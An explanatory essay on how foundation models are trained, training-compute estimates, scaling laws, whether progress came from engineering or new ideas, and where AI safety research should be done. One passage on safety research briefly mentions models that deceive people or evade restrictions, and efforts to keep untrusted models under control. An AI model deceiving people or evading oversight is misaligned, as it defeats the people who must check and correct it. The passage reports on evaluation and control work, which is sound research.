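# Is foundation model development mainly engineering, and where should AI safety research be done?

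## How foundation models are built, and why it matters where safety is studied

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are many that work with images, sound or protein sequences. Their abilities have grown very quickly, and many people in the field attribute this to more computing power, more data and better engineering, and say it took few new ideas. Safety research can be done inside the companies that build the models, in universities, or in government institutes and nonprofits, and the best place for it depends partly on whether that explanation is right.

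Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models such as Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). They wrote that the models were "not new" as technology, since deep neural networks and learning from unlabelled data both went back decades. In their account, the change was in scale, which took faster chips, far more data, and the Transformer, a 2017 network design that makes good use of chips working in parallel. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing sceptics of the approach, objected in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that models so unreliable were no foundation for anything. But they thought only the name was new, so they agreed with the Stanford group that the basic methods were old.

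### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the (usually billions of) numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning all help with this prediction, and the model learns them during training.

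Companies at the frontier publish little about how they build their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives a much fuller account of six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote them. A further stage, which the developers call mid-training, used the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

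At this point a model is good at continuing text but not yet at much else. Post-training shapes its skills and behaviour, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good work. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The K2-Horizon team made five copies of its largest model and used reinforcement learning to train each in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a program scored the outcome. The team then merged the copies by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes, and used fine-tuning on demonstrations to close the remaining gaps. Post-training took 13.3 days in total. Developers usually also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, so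 a good deal of practical safety work happens at this stage.

For K2-Horizon, pretraining used most of the computing power. That balance can shift. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, put this down to OpenAI's decision to enlarge post-training instead. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of the field.)

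### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. A short rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, another 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token.

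Take Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The rule leaves out some operations, such as those that depend on the length of the text, but this hardly changes the total. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Chinchilla's developers, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), counted the operations one type at a time for six models of different sizes. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times what the rule gives.

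Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many blocks. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model activates about 23.6 billion of its 375 billion parameters, so its pretraining took roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family uses all its parameters on every token and was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, which took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the larger model.

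The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 850 times as much as Chinchilla's. These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The rest went to other work, including experiments.

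### Scaling laws

Developers track pretraining with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0 would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%, while a loss of 2 means the correct token typically got about 13.5%.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts this loss from the model's size, its data and its training compute. The best-known form is the one Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

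L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the floor that the loss can't go below at any scale, because even an ideal predictor of text would sometimes be wrong. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimated the constants E, A, B, a and b from more than 400 training runs.

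The original estimates were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got clearly different numbers. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The corrected values are about E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

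Because the exponent a is 0.35, halving the size penalty takes a model more than seven times as large, and halving the data penalty takes nearly as large an increase in data. Returns diminish steeply, but they follow a smooth curve, which lets developers plan. The K2-Horizon team set the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) by a rule it had fitted on small models, and chose its mix of data by the test scores it predicted for full scale. Four of its models, which differ in size by a factor of nearly ten, followed almost the same curve once the team had put their losses on a common scale. This regularity is a large part of why people describe building foundation models as engineering. However, the formula predicts only a model's loss, not the particular things the model will be able to do at that loss.

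### How to split a budget: the Kaplan and Chinchilla advice

Training compute (C) is about six times the number of model parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against the amount of training text. Two papers gave conflicting advice on how to balance the two. Both are now dated, but later work still builds on them.

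Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found in 2020 that loss fell along smooth curves as models, data and compute grew, over a range of more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40. They advised growing models much faster than data, with parameter count rising as compute^0.73 and data as compute^0.27. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In practice, developers also grew models much faster than data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less text than either.

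In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were much too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. They recommended increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. This follows from the formula, because for a given compute budget C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)). Since a and b are nearly the same, that exponent is close to one half. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

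Chinchilla was their test. It had roughly Gopher's compute budget, a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its text. The corrected formula shows where the two models differ:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

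Gopher had parameters to spare and too little text, while Chinchilla's two penalties come out almost even. The gap in loss looks tiny, but most of the loss is the floor that no model can get under. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, so the same budget now bought a better model. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and a few smaller things.)

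Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the faulty first advice on the earlier experiments' fixed-length training schedule, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and on their reliance on very small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their count. These parameters form the table that turns tokens into numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model. If they are left out again, the Chinchilla formula gives an exponent close to the old 0.73 for models as small as those used in 2020. Leaving them out had looked harmless in small models, but it affected the planning of some of the largest training runs of the time.

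The 2022 advice has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, by as much as 15.2% for some models. They refitted the formula under each interpretation, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers now deliberately depart from that ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use also has to pay to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter. The older laws also assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends them to the increasingly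 common case where fresh text is limited and extra compute has to go into repeated or paraphrased material.

### Safety research and the companies

Safety researchers try to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Alignment researchers look for ways to train a model to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability researchers study the inside of the network to learn which computations produce a given behaviour. Evaluators test whether a model can help someone break into a computer system or make a weapon, and whether it deceives people or evades restrictions. Other researchers build safeguards against misuse, or monitors that watch a model while it works. The large developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, work in all of these areas. University groups also do a great deal of safety research, often on models that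 anyone can download. The K2-Horizon team ran safety tests on its own models, both in conversation and when acting as agents. Governments have set up bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research work on evaluation and on keeping untrusted models under control.

In most sciences, universities customarily do the basic research and companies turn it into products. A panel of scholars described this arrangement in 2021 in *SQ8. What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of Stanford's long-running AI100 study, and thought that the line had already blurred in AI. If progress in foundation models is mainly engineering, there is an argument for abandoning the arrangement altogether, at least for safety research.

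The argument for doing safety research inside the handful of companies at the frontier is roughly as follows. Foundation models get better through scale and engineering. Very few organizations can afford the scale. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Engineering skill is concentrated in the same few places, because people acquire it by doing very large training runs. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that research on building these models already happened almost exclusively in industry, and that most AI researchers lacked the computing power and engineering to train one. Safety researchers need to study the most capable models, change how they are trained, and test whether the changes still work at full scale. They can do that only where the models are, alongside the people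 who know how to build them. On this view, new ideas, which universities are supposed to be good at producing, would add little.

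## What counts as engineering and what counts as a new idea

People who call foundation model development "mainly engineering" may mean that the underlying ideas are old, that added compute produced most of the gains, or that most of the work in AI companies is engineering. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while another is false.

### Whether the ideas are old

A historian could test the claim about age by finding the earliest working version of each component of a modern model. Bommasani and colleagues did a short version of this for learning from unlabelled text. In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network on a task much like filling in a missing word. By 2010, researchers were using raw text to learn "word embeddings", lists of numbers that stand for words. Language models that predict the next word became popular after 2015, and Google's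 BERT followed in 2018. Bommasani and colleagues describe the change after BERT as partly sociological, because a subfield of language research became the base for nearly everyone's work in the field.

GPT-3 is harder to fit into this history because engineers normally build to a specification, and nobody had specified its ability to pick up a new task from a description in its prompt. The ability appeared when OpenAI scaled up an old method about a hundredfold from GPT-2. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to do this, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had expected it.

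Marcus and Davis agreed with the Stanford group that the ideas behind foundation models were old, but completely disagreed that those ideas would be enough. They accused the group of reinventing older ideas without noticing (they thought one passage was an awkward recasting of Steven Pinker's 1999 book *Words and Rules*) and of ignoring sixty years of other work in machine learning. In their view, AI needed explicit models of the world and reliable reasoning about how things relate, and they saw no reason to think that foundation models could, even in principle, match the specialised programs that had won at Go and poker. They also complained that the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database. Models now routinely do arithmetic and use databases, so that complaint is out of date, but the disagreement about whether old ideas are enough is still instructive.

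It is also hard to date an idea. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who argued early that scale would drive progress, gives the example of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. These networks transformed deep learning in 2015, but Branwen says that someone had published the design in 1988 and that it worked, though only at a size too small to be useful. The idea dates from 1988 if we count its first statement, or from 2015 if we count its first useful result. The claim that the ideas are old is nearly always true if we date them by their first statement, so it is rather weak.

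### Whether compute produced the gains

The best-known argument for the importance of compute is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps until progress stalls and a method with less built-in knowledge and much more computation overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.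 Sutton argues that this pattern recurs because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed.

Ideas still matter. Search, self-play and statistical models of speech were ideas, and Sutton wants more general methods like these that keep improving as computation grows. He warns against ideas that stop producing gains. In his examples, the gains came from added compute, but the winning methods were often new, so progress driven by compute doesn't always rely on old methods. Old methods can also produce gains without more compute. Chinchilla used them and outperformed Gopher with roughly the same compute budget.

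Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the case for compute more strongly. He set it out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and restated it in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and that seven things do: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two that help keep the numbers inside the network stable.

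Only three of the seven factors are quantities. The other four require finding out what works, and Amodei's account of the GPT models shows how much that can matter. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and improvement on that text carried over poorly to other kinds. The models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages, gathered by following links from Reddit. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same shift from narrow to broad training. Developers began with mathematics contests, where scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, and are moving on to code and many other tasks. His view therefore leaves room for a good deal of ingenuity, as long as it goes into the data, the objective or the stability of training.

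Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as Sutton's, but according to Patel, Sutton is sceptical of language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no person ever encounters trillions of words. He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a model starts from random numbers and a brain does not, and he guessed that the puzzle would turn out not to matter. Past gains can't settle the question, because even if compute accounts for every improvement since 2017, the next one could still need a new idea.

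The answer may also depend on the period. Simon Willison (2024) reproduced a comment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, but after GPT-3 he would have known exactly. Karpathy wrote that better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", though this might not last.

The direct test is to train the old and new methods with both small and large amounts of compute and compare the results. Suppose the old method scores 20 on an exam with little compute and 40 with a lot, while the new method scores 25 and 70. More compute alone adds 20 points and the new method alone adds 5, but together they add 50. The other 25 points come from combining the two, so any percentage split between compute and ideas has to assign those points by convention.

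Compute also helps people find ideas. Branwen argues that published papers misrepresent ideas as coming from insight, when most came from trial and error on hardware that allowed many trials. By his account, DeepMind found out how far it could cut back the search in its game-playing programs only because it had enough compute to train many versions and compare them. This is an outside observer's interpretation, not a measurement, but if it is even partly right, some of the progress that histories credit to ideas was due to the budget for experiments.

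### Whether the work is engineering

The claim about work in AI companies has the least public evidence. The obvious test would be records of how staff spend their time. Job titles don't help much, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both used "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers. Spending is only a little more informative, because much of a developer's computing budget goes to experiments, which both scientists and engineers run.

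Even perfect records of daily work would show little about where the gains came from. In a company of a thousand people, 990 might keep the computers running and clean the data while ten work out a method that accounts for most of the year's improvement. Another company might employ hundreds of researchers whose ideas mostly fail, and its progress might come from buying a lot of chips. The claim about daily work still matters because it is relevant to which skills a safety researcher needs and where people learn them, regardless of where the ideas came from.

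### Six hard cases

From here on, engineering means making known methods work at larger scale, more reliably or with better inputs. A new idea is a method or principle that produces results that scaling up older methods could not feasibly produce. In everyday speech, people usually call an idea new if nobody had thought of it before. Most of the developments that people argue about are new in one of these senses but not the other.

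The Transformer was a new idea by the working definition, although most of its parts were already known. Before 2017, most language networks were recurrent, which means that they read a text one token at a time and carried a summary forward, so work on the 500th token had to wait for the 499th. Since 2014, some of these networks had also used attention, a mechanism that lets a network look directly at any other part of the text. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrence and kept the attention, along with residual connections developed for image recognition. They found that a network could do without recurrence, which let chips work on all the tokens of a text at once during training. The idea was moderately novel, but it had a large effect because a larger recurrent network of the old kind would have left much of the hardware idle. Much of what compute has achieved since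 then depended on the Transformer. Newer recurrent designs avoid the bottleneck and come fairly close to Transformers, so part of the advantage came from parallel training rather than from attention itself.

Chinchilla is nearly the opposite. DeepMind used the familiar network and training method, and contributed a measurement that overturned published advice. That was new knowledge, but it made a limited difference at first. By the corrected scaling law, a developer who had kept enlarging Gopher by the 2020 recipe would have matched Chinchilla's predicted loss with about three times Gopher's compute. That was expensive but feasible, so at that scale the correction counts as engineering. But the old recipe's disadvantage grows with the budget. At a hundred times Gopher's compute, it needs six or seven times as much compute as an even split does for the same loss, and the same correction may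 look more like a breakthrough.

The mixture of experts is an old idea. In 1991 Robert Jacobs and colleagues described a set of small networks with a gate that chooses among them. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made it work with thousands of experts and found a way to stop the gate from sending everything to the same few. The saving in compute is smaller than the share of inactive parameters suggests, because a model of the same total size that used all its parameters every time would normally be better. Whether this counts as a new idea depends on whether developers could have afforded the extra compute for an ordinary model, and for the biggest models they often could not.

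These definitions don't clearly classify FlashAttention. Attention scores the tokens in a text against one another, so a text of n tokens produces an n × n table of scores. Standard programs wrote the whole table to the chip's main memory and read it back, and they spent much of their time moving data. FlashAttention, published by Tri Dao and colleagues in 2022, processes the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the processor. Each row of scores has to be divided by its total, which is available only after the last block, so the program keeps a running total and rescales its partial answer as each block comes in. Researchers at Nvidia had published the running-total method in 2018, and others at Google had used a similar method to save memory. The new step was to organise the entire calculation around the movement of data.

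FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding, but does slightly more arithmetic because it recomputes some blocks instead of storing them. It therefore has no compute-equivalent gain when measured in FLOP, even though it makes training faster. But at the 512,000 tokens that K2-Horizon can take in, standard attention would have to store a table of about 262 billion entries for each of the model's many attention units, which is far too many. So FlashAttention looks like pure engineering if we only count operations, but like a far-reaching idea if we need models to read long documents.

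The working definition classifies the filtering of web data as engineering too easily, since it includes "better inputs" by stipulation. Programmers have used classifiers to sort documents for decades, for example in spam filters. OpenAI used one to choose text for GPT-3, and developers have since had large models grade sample pages for educational value and trained small, fast classifiers to imitate the grades. The new part is knowing which criteria make a better model, which people learn by trying many of them. A filter would also meet the definition of a new idea if unfiltered text could match its results only at a prohibitive cost. Bommasani and colleagues remarked that industry recognised the importance of curating data while AI research undervalued it, and prestige may explain some of the reluctance to call a filter an idea.

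Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses tasks that software can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that have to pass tests. Ronald Williams published the basic update rule in 1992, and DeepMind's Go programs learned from wins and losses. By 2024, training could start from a pretrained language model, which already solves some hard problems by luck or imitation and so provides some success to reinforce. Branwen, speaking shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, recalled that large reinforcement-learning projects had fizzled outside simulated games, and that pretraining had supplied the missing base. The method's novelty is slight, but its reach may be the greatest of any case since the Transformer, if longer pretraining alone could not have produced the same skill at mathematics and code at a feasible cost. Amodei sees it as one more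 objective that scales, and someone who calls it a breakthrough could agree with him on all the facts.

The phrase "feasible cost" also makes each verdict depend on when it is made. As computation gets cheaper, the older method can achieve results that once required a better one, so a method that first counted as a new idea may later count only as a cost saving.

### Engineering as a source of knowledge

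The contrast between engineering and new ideas assumes that engineers apply what others discover. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, spent much of his later career arguing against this assumption. In his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, he called technology "an autonomous body of knowledge".

In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), Vincenti gave an example from his own work. In 1946 a new theory predicted that a triangular wing at supersonic speed would have much less drag if its thickest part lay well forward. Vincenti's group built two triangular wings, only one of them with the forward design, and tested them in a wind tunnel at about one and a half times the speed of sound. The forward design had more drag than the other. The theory left out friction, so the group suspected that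 the air close to the wing was turning turbulent, which increases friction. To check, they spent about a month adapting a British technique. They coated the wings with glycerin, ran the tunnel until the turbulent areas had dried, and dusted on talcum powder, which stuck only where the surface was still wet. Smooth flow covered about a quarter of the forward design and three quarters of the other, which showed that the forward shape had increased friction drag while reducing the kind of drag the theory covered.

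Vincenti says the group worked much as scientists do, but its goal was to learn whether designers could rely on a theory. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla was similar, because it tested a formula that developers relied on. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) lists the six kinds of knowledge in Vincenti's scheme, which run from the basic principle on which a device operates to measured data and rules of thumb. The Transformer would belong with the basic principles, and a scaling law with the theories and data. Stacey and colleagues think Vincenti overlooked methods, the explicit procedures that engineers teach one another, which would include a recipe for reinforcement learning. Vincenti also listed invention among seven activities that generate engineering knowledge. On his account, many advances are both engineering and new ideas, so it makes no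 sense to ask which of the two an advance was.

An engineer also doesn't have to understand why an invention works. William Hammack and John Anderson give an example in their 2022 essay *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The chemical engineer Frances Arnold adapted an enzyme to work in a harsh solvent by altering it at random, keeping the versions that did best and repeating this for ten rounds. Some scientists objected that this was not science because it explained nothing about how proteins function. When Arnold accepted her share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the method, she said that she and her colleagues still struggled to explain the results. Much of the work on foundation models has also produced results that are hard to explain, including GPT-3's unexpected abilities.

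The political scientist Donald Stokes replaced the usual line from basic to applied research with two separate questions: whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding, and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he studied the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison sought useful devices. Louis Pasteur studied microbes both to explain disease and fermentation and to control them, and Stokes named research with both aims "Pasteur's quadrant". Choosing a filter for web data by trial is usually Edison's kind of work. The scaling laws belong in Pasteur's quadrant, because Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues wanted to understand how error depends in general on model size and data, and also to spend a training budget well.

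After Vincenti and Stokes, the contrast between engineering and new ideas is of little use for sorting people or kinds of work. Researchers can still measure how much more compute the older method would have needed, but that measurement doesn't show what sort of institution an advance will come from. DeepMind, a company laboratory, produced Chinchilla's general finding about how models learn. FlashAttention, a piece of engineering that depends on the sizes of a chip's memories, came from Stanford and the University at Buffalo.

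## How much progress came from computing power and how much from better methods

Researchers compare better methods with computing power by estimating how much more compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. Recent estimates of this gain for language models range from about 30% a year to tenfold a year. Differences in data and definitions explain some of the disagreement, but a good part of it comes from a property of the measure itself that most estimates left out until 2025.

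### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of the old method's compute budget. If the gain is 3 at a given budget, the new method matches the old one's performance with a third of that compute.

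Most earlier work treated the gain as a single number. Whether that is right depends on how the two methods improve with compute. Take a simple scaling law with compute as its only input:

L = E + K/C^a

E is the floor, as in the Chinchilla formula. K is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Let the new method have the same floor but its own constant K′ and exponent a′. The two methods reach the same loss when

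K/C^a = K′/(C/f)^a′

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (K/K′)^(1/a′) × C^(1 − a/a′)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the budget, and the improvement is scale-dependent. With a = 0.05 and a′ = 0.10, f grows as the square root of C, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about 32. A method with a gain of 3 in a university's experiment would, unchanged, have a gain of about 95 at a company with a thousand times the budget.

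C in this formula is the older method's compute budget. In practice, people usually start from the budget of an actual new model and calculate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. If C is the new model's budget, the gain grows as C^(a′/a − 1), and in the same example a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by a thousand. Both calculations describe the same pair of curves, so a quoted gain means little unless it comes with a budget and the method that budget belongs to.

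### An estimate from published models

Much of the debate concerns an estimate that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the results of more than 200 language models from those years on standard test texts. To represent steadily improving methods, they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for a little more every year. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (8.4 in their preferred version, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3).

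Extrapolating from 2014, the date of the earliest model with known training compute, the paper estimates a total gain of around 22,000-fold by 2023. Later papers usually quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the data. The figure is imprecise over either period because small changes in the halving time change it greatly. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, the gain over nine years is only about 7,400-fold, but if it halves every 7.5 months, the gain is 22,000-fold.

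Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so even on this estimate it contributed more than methods did. Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement directly. Because compute and methods interact, they used Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each factor with its average contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In the earlier exam example, compute alone adds 20 points, the new method alone adds 5, and both together add 50. The method adds 5 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 17.5, and compute gets the other 32.5.

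By this rule, larger models and more data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, depending on the models compared. Better methods accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only about 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7. They assumed that switching to a Transformer cut the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, that growth would tend to show up in their fit as yearly progress, because compute budgets were also rising each year.

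They warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in small models, and noted that they had never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data. They also tried formulas in which the exponents could change over time. These predicted held-out results nearly as well as the formula they chose, so the data could not clearly show whether the exponents change.

### Rerunning the old methods

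Gundlach and colleagues tested the figure by experiment. (Neil Thompson, an economist of computing at MIT, is an author of both papers.) They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or reverts one component to see how much it contributed. They took a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with modern components, swapped in one older component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

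The savings were modest. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from applying normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a sensible range) before each block of the network instead of after it. Switching from the older SGD optimiser to AdamW gave 1.67×, and rotary encoding, a newer way of marking word order, gave 1.44×. A newer activation function (the simple curve that each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17×, and changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

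Researchers often multiply such gains together, which turned out to exaggerate them. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once to make a "retro" Transformer like the 2017 original, multiplication predicted a gain of 3.55 for the modern version. The fitted curves gave 1.33. (Individual training runs gave 2.7, so the size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it.)

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains from each component predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They suggest that components work best with others from the same period.

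Together, the tested changes gave less than a tenfold gain at this scale. Estimates from other papers contribute further factors of about 2 for the mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

They then trained LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the increase came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and six years of refinements to the Transformer added little.

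It is easy to see what this does at a larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as typical of 2023. On their fitted curve, a retro Transformer trained with that much compute gets to within about 0.81 of the floor. An LSTM on its own curve would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to get there, roughly 1,400 times as much. (The published exponents are rounded, and the paper's own figure is about 1,300.) With the remaining improvements the total comes to 3,360, which breaks down like this:

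| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 split of the budget | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction to that split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

Because gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. Combining the twofold estimate for mixtures of experts with the 1.33-fold estimate for later refinements to the Transformer gives roughly the last row. The second row is probably too high, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from the original Chinchilla constants. The corrected constants give a little over 2. Using them would mostly move credit from the Chinchilla correction to the Transformer and leave the total about the same, since the total depends on the measured curves.

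Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trained a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts every year and changed only the budget, raising it about 3.5-fold each time. Its methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two fitted curves widens as the budget grows. The same models have a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer, so with that baseline the measured improvement is 0% a year.

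Both figures are correct, but "63% a year" does not measure how fast researchers come up with better methods, since in this example they came up with none. A forecaster who extends the 63% into a period when budgets stop growing would be badly wrong.

### How firm the reconstruction is

The slopes come from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a 2017 design, and the largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in a slope greatly changes the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they varied the gap without fixing the curves to a measured point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

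The first range includes the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues, so the two papers don't clearly disagree about the total, though they do disagree about what it consists of. In all these variations, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the progress.

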